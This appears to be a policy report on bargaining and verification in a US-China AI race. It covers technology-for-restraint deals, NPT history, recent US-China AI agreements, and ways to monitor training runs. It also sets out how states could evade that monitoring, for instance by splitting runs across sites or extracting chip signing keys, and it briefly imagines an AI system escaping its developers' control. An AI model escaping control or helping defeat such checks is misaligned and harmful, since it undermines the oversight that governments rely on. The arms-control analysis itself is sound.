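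Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research and agrees to come second. The leader does not restrain its own research, and it passes on older discoveries as it makes new ones, so the gap between them stays the same. The laggard gets technology without paying to develop it, and the leader no longer has to worry about losing. Both suffer fewer accidents, because only one state is doing risky research and it shares only what it has already tested. If either side breaks the bargain, the race resumes.

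The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out. But the leader would keep advancing while the laggard did no research, and eventually the laggard would be too far behind to race. The leader could then stop paying and lose nothing. A laggard that foresaw this would return to research while it still had a chance, and a leader that expected it to do so would have no reason to make the last payment. The same reasoning rules out each earlier payment, so the deal might never begin. A single payment in advance is no better, because the laggard could take the money and keep racing.

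Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, so the leader always has a reason to keep sharing. Money can still work when discoveries are rare, because the laggard can expect many payments before the gap becomes too wide.

The leader might prefer to let the laggard use its AI models without teaching it how to build them. This access would be more like a payment than a transfer of knowledge, because the laggard would gain useful services but lose its ability to compete. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests a partial remedy in which special chips would let the laggard run a shared model privately without being able to copy it. The leader could not withdraw that model later, but it could still refuse to share the next one.

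### Neither too close nor too far behind

*The IAEA Solution* finds that when the rewards of being ahead are high, a bargain can prevent a race only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too large nor too small. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose reaching the milestone first is worth 100 more to either state than coming second. If the laggard races, its research earns it a net 10 even if it never wins, and the leader loses 5 from the laggard's accidents. If the leader shares its technology instead, the laggard gains 40 and the leader gives up 20 in profits.

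| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from racing (40 from the deal) | Leader's loss from a race (20 from the deal) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | 10 | The leader refuses to share, so they race |
| 20% | 30 | 25 | Both accept the deal |
| 40% | 50 | 45 | The laggard refuses to stop, so they race |

With these numbers, a deal is possible only if the laggard's chance is between 15% and 30%. The leader could offer more to a closer rival, but sharing more technology would also narrow the gap and improve the laggard's chance in a race.

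A wide gap can prevent a race under other conditions. If research cost the laggard 10 more than it earned, a laggard with less than a 10% chance of winning would give up without any offer. If the laggard's accidents did 25 units of harm to the leader instead of 5, the leader would share its technology however far behind the laggard was.

A large prize can make this kind of bargain easier to reach. If coming first were worth only 20 more than coming second, the leader would share only with a laggard that had more than a 75% chance of winning, which no laggard has. A large prize made agreements harder in the earlier examples because the leader had to give it up, but here the leader keeps it.

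*The IAEA Solution* also finds that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. A laggard that does secret research spends resources on work it could have had for free, and an accident might expose the research. If the laggard cannot see what the leader has discovered, the two can agree that the leader will share technology on a regular schedule. These points are less reassuring when the milestone is near, because one hidden discovery could then end the race.

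A leader can trade only what it can withhold. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the follower starts six months behind, 81% of the follower's early progress comes from the leader's discoveries spreading to it. A follower that already gets this much without an agreement may not promise much in return for the rest.

What the leader shares also matters. In the same model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up with a paused leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If both countries instead commit to verified safety research, their pause can last 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

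Safety technology can also benefit the state that gives it away. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons.

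### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known trade of technology for restraint is the NPT. The United States and the Soviet Union at first drafted little more than a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear powers and everyone else. Several of these countries, including India, Sweden and West Germany, had the industry to build a bomb within years. The final text therefore also promised "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses.

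| Members | What they give | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China | Civilian nuclear technology, and promises not to help others get the bomb and to negotiate disarmament | They keep their weapons, and the other members renounce theirs |
| All other members | A promise never to get nuclear weapons, and inspections to check it | Civilian nuclear technology, and the same promise from their neighbours |

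This fits the model fairly well, because the nuclear powers made concessions to countries close enough to building a bomb to worry them. But the nuclear powers already had the bomb, so no member had to concede a race that was still open. A country can also run power stations without learning how to build a warhead, while most knowledge about training AI models would help with almost any kind of AI.

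In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) count nine nuclear-armed states with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea is the only country that joined as a non-nuclear member and then built a bomb, although several other members tried.

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and later bought a research reactor from France. Israel bombed the reactor in 1981. Iraq then tried to enrich uranium in secret while international inspectors kept visiting its declared sites. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it also began a rushed project to extract bomb material from reactor fuel that the inspectors were monitoring. The 1991 Gulf War stopped both efforts.

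North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, after the Soviet Union made membership a condition for supplying nuclear power stations. The Soviet Union never delivered them. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium plants in exchange for fuel oil and a promise of two modern reactors. This was close to a pure trade of technology for restraint, and it stopped plutonium production for eight years. But the reactors fell far behind schedule, and in 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea restarted its plants and left the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

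North Korea had kept its ability to resume its nuclear program, as Stafford and Trager's bargain requires. That ability gave Washington a reason to keep its side of the deal, but it also helped North Korea build a bomb soon after the deal collapsed.

Libya secretly bought enrichment equipment on the black market and gave it up in 2003. Syria almost certainly built a secret reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Iran hid an enrichment plant until an opposition group exposed it in 2002.

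Iran is still a member, but its part in the bargain has largely broken down. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Attacks hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that Iran has not let inspectors back into the sites bombed in 2025. Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In September 2026 Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026).

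Iranian officials can argue that accepting inspections did not protect their country from two nuclear-armed states, one of which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). American officials can answer that the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found Iran in breach of its obligations. This dispute helped to prevent agreement at the treaty's 2026 review conference, the third in a row to end without one. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, also report that the five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments on their own disarmament from the draft.

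### Did the technology make the difference?

Civilian nuclear technology usually came with other inducements or threats, so its own effect is hard to isolate.

| Country | Civilian technology | Allied protection | Outside pressure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | American reactor technology and fuel | No formal alliance | Little | Gave up plans for a bomb in the 1960s |
| South Korea | American reactors | United States | Strong, from the United States | Gave up its programme in the 1970s |
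| Ukraine | Russian reactor fuel | None, only written assurances | Strong, from the United States and Russia | Sent its Soviet warheads to Russia by 1996 |
| India | Canadian research reactor | No formal alliance | Little before 1974 | Tested a nuclear device in 1974 |
| North Korea | Promised reactors | China, by treaty | Sanctions and threats | Tested a bomb in 2006 |

South Korea's nuclear restraint owed much to its alliance with the United States. In the 1970s Washington threatened to cut security ties and withhold money for civilian reactors unless South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. The threat worked because South Korea depended on the United States for both, so American leverage came from troops as well as from shared technology.

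Sweden is better evidence that sharing technology can encourage restraint, because it had no formal ally and faced little pressure, though it may have counted on American help in a war. But suppliers can ask for too little in return. India received a reactor without having to renounce nuclear explosives, and used plutonium from it in its first nuclear test.

The statistical evidence is also mixed. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in 2009 that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes, while NPT members were less likely to. Rebecca Davis Gibbons found in 2020 that the prospect of such help persuaded some countries to join the NPT after suppliers made membership a condition. Both findings can be right, because a country may join the treaty to get help and then learn skills from it that are useful for making a bomb. The rate among members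 may also be lower because countries with no interest in a bomb were more willing to join.

Shared technology probably made the most difference to countries that had little interest in the bomb or already had another source of protection. China is a harder case because it does not rely on an ally for its security and would be conceding the AI race to the country it has most reason to fear.

### A promise not to use the advantage

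A laggard will accept a bargain that lets the leader win only if it can tolerate losing. Suppose the laggard in the earlier example feared that a victorious leader would destroy it, and so valued winning at 1,000 instead of 100. It would then accept shared technology only if its chance of winning a race were below 3%, but a leader that far ahead would not offer any.

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure such a rival. The United States would keep developing AI but promise not to threaten other countries' survival, even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The aim is to protect the United States, since a frightened rival might start a preventive war.

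Because anyone can make a promise, governments may need costly signals, which are actions that reveal their intentions or change their incentives by imposing a cost. Some of these signals fail because an aggressive government would be as willing to send them as a restrained one. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 50, and destroying its rival would be worth 200 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. Spending 40 on a gesture of goodwill would not show which kind of government it was, because either would pay 40 to avoid the war. The gesture would have to cost more than 250 to deter the aggressive government from making it, but the restrained government would pay no more than 50.

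A government can instead tie its hands by arranging to face a penalty only if it breaks its promise. If the penalty for attacking the rival were more than 200, even an aggressive government would not attack, so the rival would not need to find out which kind of government it faced.

A penalty that large is hard to find. A state with a decisive advantage could ignore other governments' disapproval, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained. Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike. But Patell and Guest point out that a 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than a week. The bill might not have covered a quick attack with automated weapons.

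The strongest measures would remove the leader's option of attacking. The United States could train its AI systems to refuse to design weapons for destroying another state, or build weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. But developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse such requests reliably. A rival would also need to know that the United States had no secret systems without these limits, that its permitted research had not produced a dangerous weapon, and that its current AI would not help build an unrestricted successor. A simpler limit, such as a missile that shuts down inside the rival's airspace, might be easier to check, but it would restrict only that weapon.

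### When power and intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to a credible promise. The first is an extreme form of the commitment problem, in which a penalty that looks ruinous today might be trivial to a country that AI had made much richer and stronger. The second is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and gaining great power may make existing leaders more aggressive.

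In 1994, as Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia was then weak and led by Boris Yeltsin. Twenty years later, a stronger Russia under Vladimir Putin seized Crimea.

In Patell and Guest's model, a rival will refrain from preventive war only if the chance that a restrained leader later turns aggressive is no more than c/V, where c is what the rival would lose by fighting that war and V is what it would lose if the leader attacked after gaining its advantage. If c is 20 and V is 200, the rival can tolerate at most a 10% chance, and one election could raise its estimate above that.

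But this calculation assumes the leader is certain to gain a decisive advantage. If the rival sees only a 25% chance of that, it can tolerate a 40% chance that the leader will turn aggressive. Patell and Guest therefore think that several weak measures together might be enough to prevent a war, and that the measures might need to last only until the rival catches up.

The benefit of uncertainty could disappear when the rival most needs reassurance. As American AI improved, the rival might become more certain that a decisive advantage was possible, and the chance of aggression it could tolerate would fall back towards 10%. The United States would do better to offer guarantees early, although it would have less reason at that stage to think they were necessary.

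### Chips as a hostage

One of Patell and Guest's more ambitious ideas is to place AI chips in escrow, with a third party holding them as security for a promise. The United States would put many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them over the internet. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could use them there, whereas money in escrow would eventually have to be returned, and the United States could wait until then to attack.

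The penalty could shrink quickly. Suppose half of America's computing power is in escrow and half is at home. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes a doubling every six months. If the half at home grows at that rate and the United States sends no more chips abroad, the escrowed chips will make up only 11% of the total after 18 months. The parties could require regular new deposits, but someone would then have to count the chips at home.

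The United States might also take the chips back by force. It would have to surprise the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than surprising the rival alone, but a state able to disarm a nuclear power might manage it. If American AI had already designed the necessary weapons, destroying the chips might come too late to prevent an attack. The host could also steal the models or threaten to seize the chips in an unrelated dispute. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such a loss of sovereignty today, and they think it is unclear whether it should.

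A laggard might want more than a promise about how the leader would use its power. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* predicts that leaders will prefer to guarantee that they will not threaten other countries' survival, which would let them keep most of the benefits of being ahead. But the laggard might be too weak to insist on new terms by the time an unforeseen weapon appeared. It therefore has reason to demand, while it still has bargaining power, that the leader share its best models or give it a veto over new AI projects.

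## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what a verified limit would need

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about serious incidents. According to the American treasury secretary, they had also agreed to keep people involved in major military decisions. They had not agreed to limit the AI either country builds or to let each other check anything.

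### Three agreements, none of them a treaty

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and, according to the White House, affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The United States had made this its own policy in 2022, so the statement required nothing new of it. Neither country could check the other's compliance without examining its nuclear command system, which is among a state's most closely guarded secrets. Even an inspector who saw the system would have trouble judging whether an officer with two minutes to approve a computer's recommendation was really in control.

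Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The official texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side, are nearly identical, though the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and China's State Council "in November 2026". The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese text still calls it AI.

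The channel is mostly undefined. The White House did not say what would count as an incident, although American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). As of mid-November, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

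The evidence for the newest agreement is one official's description. On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower rule, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Many navies have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, which the broader rule would seem to forbid and the narrower one would probably allow.

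China's published accounts of the meeting do not mention military decisions. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should guard against safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. A longer Chinese account, 杨 and 王's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026), reports that Trump proposed cooperation on farm products, energy and superintelligence, but it does not mention armed forces either. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but neither side has explained how the rule would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). China could later deny having accepted either version.

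### Has the dialogue met?

On 24 September China's commerce ministry said China and the United States had just held their first dialogue on AI, during trade talks in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. This explains why both governments' September texts refer to the "next" exchange. Officials from the two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden.

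The November round is harder to confirm. Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting on 19 November, but the Chinese accounts do not mention a separate session on AI. On 24 November, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as scheduled for that month. The leaders clearly discussed AI in Shenzhen, but it is uncertain whether officials also held the promised working session.

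Chinese negotiators had apparently hoped for something specific. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from a Chinese state-media account, listed three possible directions for November. The governments could agree on which risks count as severe. They could decide which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to. They could also make AI governance part of their wider exchanges and let more countries be heard. A deadline for reporting incidents and a penalty for failing to report them would turn the channel into a small restraint agreement, since each side would give up the option of staying silent.

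### What the agreements cost the leader

| | November 2024 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Human control over nuclear use | Talks, and a channel for incidents | Human involvement in major military operations |
| Who has confirmed it | Both governments | Both governments | The United States |
| Can the other side check? | No | It can see whether talks happen, but not whether a rival hid an incident | No |
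| Cost to the United States | Almost none | Some embarrassment, and clues about its models | Small, unless faster automated forces become decisive |

None of these agreements slows the development of AI, and the American government has been open about not wanting them to. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented American chips took effect on the day the two presidents met in Shenzhen.

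The talks may still be useful. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. An alert about an AI system that has escaped its developers' control would help both countries, whichever is ahead. But agreements that require so little sacrifice are poor evidence that a leader would accept one that requires much more.

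### A training run that someone has to declare

Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, describes a more demanding agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that used more than a set amount of computation on certain chips, and would let the other monitor it. Undeclared runs above the threshold would be forbidden. The agreement would give each country warning of the other's large runs but would not limit their size.

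The agreement would need chip inventories, outside evidence, records of chip use, inspections and a response to violations. Daley sets no threshold, so this report assumes one of 10²⁶ operations, the level at which a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report training runs. It also assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

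| H100 chips | Days to reach the threshold | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 | 14 megawatts |
| 20,000 | 145 | 28 megawatts |
| 100,000 | 29 | 140 megawatts |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 1,400 megawatts |

Inspectors would start by counting chips. If a country had a million H100s and could account for 98% of them, the other 20,000 could reach the threshold in less than five months. Smuggling makes the count harder. Smugglers may have taken 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024. Those chips are surely not all H100s in one network, but if they were, they could reach the threshold in three weeks. An honest inventory would require China to admit to having them and the United States to forgive it.

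Satellite images and electricity records could then help find sites missing from the inventory. A site drawing 140 megawatts needs large power lines and cooling equipment, and Epoch AI has already used images of such equipment to estimate what a Huawei data centre contains. A site drawing 28 megawatts looks much more like an ordinary data centre or factory. Outside evidence is therefore most useful for finding the projects that could break out fastest, but it might miss a smaller, slower one.

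Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still need to know what its chips are doing. Under Daley's plan, national laws would oblige laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large clusters to keep records that they could not alter without leaving a trace. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with the chip inventory, and it could check a random sample instead of reading them all. If 2% of the records at a site came from a forbidden run, and an inspector could always recognise one, a check of 100 records would have an 87% chance of finding at least one, and a check of 150 would have a 95% chance. Sampling would not detect a forbidden run at a site that nobody had declared.

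If the evidence looked suspicious, the secretariat would ask for "managed access", an inspection under agreed restrictions. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a host to delay access for up to 108 hours. Given that long, an operator could delete a model or change the software on its machines, though it would struggle to hide the machines. Inspectors would therefore depend on records collected before the dispute began.

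The parties would agree in advance on what counted as a serious breach and what the penalties would be. Daley suggests closer inspection, or suspending access to each other's markets. The United States has already used much of the market penalty by restricting chip sales, so China would have less to lose from breaking the agreement.

### How doubt and secrecy feed each other

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also be used to spy. Both numbers were judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, not scientific calculations. The treaty signed that year banned all nuclear tests except underground ones, which were the hardest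 to verify.

Daley starts from the transparency–security trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe and argues that AI would turn it into a loop. A government worried about spying gives inspectors less information. Its rival becomes less sure that the inspected government is complying, and opponents of the agreement in the rival's country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the inspected government more worried about spying.

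Better technology could make this worse. An AI system that can spot a forbidden training run in a set of records might also work out how often a laboratory runs experiments, when its chips fail or which sites do military work. The inspected country also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same data years later with better tools. It might therefore offer less information as its rival's monitoring improved.

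Opponents can also exploit real technical doubts. A country could muffle an underground nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large cavity. Critics of a complete test ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley takes this example from Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification and expects similar arguments over every imaginable way to hide a training run.

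The loop is a plausible prediction, but there is no direct evidence for it because no rivals have yet tried to monitor each other's AI training. Such loops also don't always continue until talks fail. The superpowers eventually accepted intrusive inspections of missiles, and in 1996 negotiators finished a treaty banning all nuclear tests, with an international monitoring network. But the test ban took 33 years to negotiate, and it has still not entered into force.

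Daley thinks governments could slow the loop by designing systems that report compliance and as little else as possible. The inspected country would be able to check what the system had collected, kept and passed on. He also wants experts from both sides to test the methods before negotiators commit to positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades doing this for nuclear tests, and the 1996 treaty later used its work. For AI, experts would instead have to run the tests in short cycles that they could repeat as the technology changed.

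### What Daley concedes

Daley's agreement makes sense only if both countries want to avoid being surprised. He assumes that each expects the other to keep developing AI, that neither thinks a short lead will become a lasting monopoly, and that the burden of an emergency effort to catch up would outweigh the benefits of secrecy. He accepts that if a large lead would bring a durable, decisive advantage, the leader would have no incentive to join, however good the monitoring.

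Early notice of a training run can hurt the leader less than the extra time it gives the laggard suggests. If a model takes six months to train and prepare for release, a laggard that learns of the run on its first day instead of at release gains six months to respond, which is most of the American lead by several estimates. But the laggard wouldn't learn how to copy the run, and it may already have guessed from the data centre's construction that one was coming. The leader would lose some surprise but keep its chips, its methods and the right to continue.

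There is little sign in American policy that Daley's conditions hold. Bessent said in the same CNBC interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because this was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A government could believe that and still value warnings, particularly if it feared that China had a secret project. It would be less willing to give warnings if it thought its own next model might decide the contest with China.

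### How ready the tools are

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND, describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate devices attached to them, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Anyone cheating would have to defeat several methods at once. The RAND team thinks states could eventually verify compliance this way, but notes that some of the technology does not yet exist or has not been seriously tested against attempts to break it.

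| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | Where large data centres are, and roughly how big | In use |
| Declarations by developers | Who is training a large model | In use in the European Union, but for a regulator and not a rival |
| Location checks | That a chip is near where its owner says | Software exists, but an owner can disconnect the chip |
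| Attestation by current chips | Which software a chip is running | On sale, but weak against the chip's own owner |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether their activity matches the declared work | Needs development and hostile testing |
| Chips that enforce rules | That a forbidden run cannot start | Needs new chips |

Location checks rely on the limited speed of signals. A signal in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a trusted computer sends a chip a request and gets a reply within ten milliseconds, the chip cannot be more than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can make the reply slower but not faster. By December 2025, Nvidia had built optional software to locate its chips, mainly as a response to smuggling. A chip that never responds might be hidden, broken or switched off.

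Attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report on its identity and software, could provide more information. The chip signs the report with a secret key installed by the manufacturer, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the report is genuine. Nvidia has offered this since the H100, so that customers renting a chip can be sure the cloud company isn't reading their data. To verify an agreement, the chip would also have to count its operations and report whether they belonged to a declared run.

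The current version assumes that an attacker has limited access to the hardware. In October 2025 a research project called *TEE.fail* extracted signing keys from server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. With those keys, an attacker could make unprotected work on an Nvidia chip appear protected. A state that wanted to break an AI agreement would own its chips, could take some apart and could spend far more.

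A stronger design, known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would seal each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that checked the chip's work against agreed rules. If a country's computing power doubled every six months and every new chip had the device, the sealed chips would provide 94% of the total after two years. But the old chips would still be as capable as they are today, so someone would have to account for them until they wore out.

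Cryptography might reduce what any of these systems reveals. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement, such as "this run stayed below the threshold", without disclosing the data behind it. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced the information leaked in six limited verification tasks. He calls the idea that a complete system could do the same against a hostile state conjecture. The proof would also cover only the chips that took part in it.

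### What a threshold would miss

A country might train a model at a site it had not declared. Monitoring makes this harder because the country would have to obtain chips, electricity and staff without leaving records. Large secret projects have survived before, including the Soviet biological weapons programme, but its laboratories needed much less electricity than a large AI training site, which can use as much as a small city.

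A developer could also divide a run among several sites, companies or countries so each part stayed below the threshold. Connections between distant sites are slower than those within one building, which wastes some computing power, but better methods can reduce the loss. Daley treats this as an accounting problem, because inspectors might see every part and still fail to add them up. Other countries that host chips would have to join, or at least share their records.

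More efficient algorithms would weaken the threshold even if nobody cheated. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for two years, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now would need an eighth as many, and 10,000 chips could train it in 36 days instead of 289. The parties could lower the threshold to match, but they would then have to monitor many more companies, most of them doing harmless work and all with secrets to protect.

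Developers can improve a model after training without another large training run. A finished model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to reason, and developers can give it better tools or run thousands of copies together. Daley therefore regards training compute as a useful warning sign for the near future, and expects the parties would have to keep changing what they monitored.

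### Would the warning come in time?

A warning helps only if there is time to act on it. In this example, a secret training run takes three months, and its owner needs three more to turn the model into a breakout. The other side already has the data centres, so it can respond by training a rival model in three months. These figures are assumptions, as are the times below, which are in months from the start of the secret run.

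| | Undeclared site | Declared site, monthly records | Declared site, continuous attestation and agreed penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Inspect and decide | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Respond | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 9 | 6 | 3.75 |
| Compared with breakout at 6 months | 3 months late | Just in time | 2.25 months to spare |

At the undeclared site, the cheater would finish training a month before anyone noticed. Daley wants monitoring during training because, he says, finding a run after someone has trained and copied the model gives governments information but not a warning. With monthly records, the other side would reach its decision just as training ended. Only continuous attestation would leave it time to confront the cheater during the run.

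The margin would shrink or disappear if AI sped up the work that follows training. If breakout came after four months instead of six, the other side would have about a week to spare with continuous attestation and would be two months late with monthly records. If breakout came after three months, every response in the table would be too late. A laggard that first had to build a data centre would be late in all these cases, however much notice the agreement required from a side that withdrew openly.

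Two months to inspect and decide may also be optimistic, since the dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk lasted six years. Governments have to rule out mistakes, persuade allies and weigh the violation against everything else they want from the other side. In the example, deciding on penalties in advance saves a month and a half, twice as much as switching from monthly to continuous records saves.

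Automatic penalties, though, would make false alarms more harmful. Suppose the secretariat monitored 100 sites and each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in any month. There would be about 12 false alarms a year. If a real violation occurred once a decade, the parties would face about 120 false alarms for each real one, and few governments would then let trade be suspended or a race restarted automatically. They would want officials who knew each other and could settle most alarms within days. Officials could practise this through the incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September, once the two governments agree on what counts as an incident.
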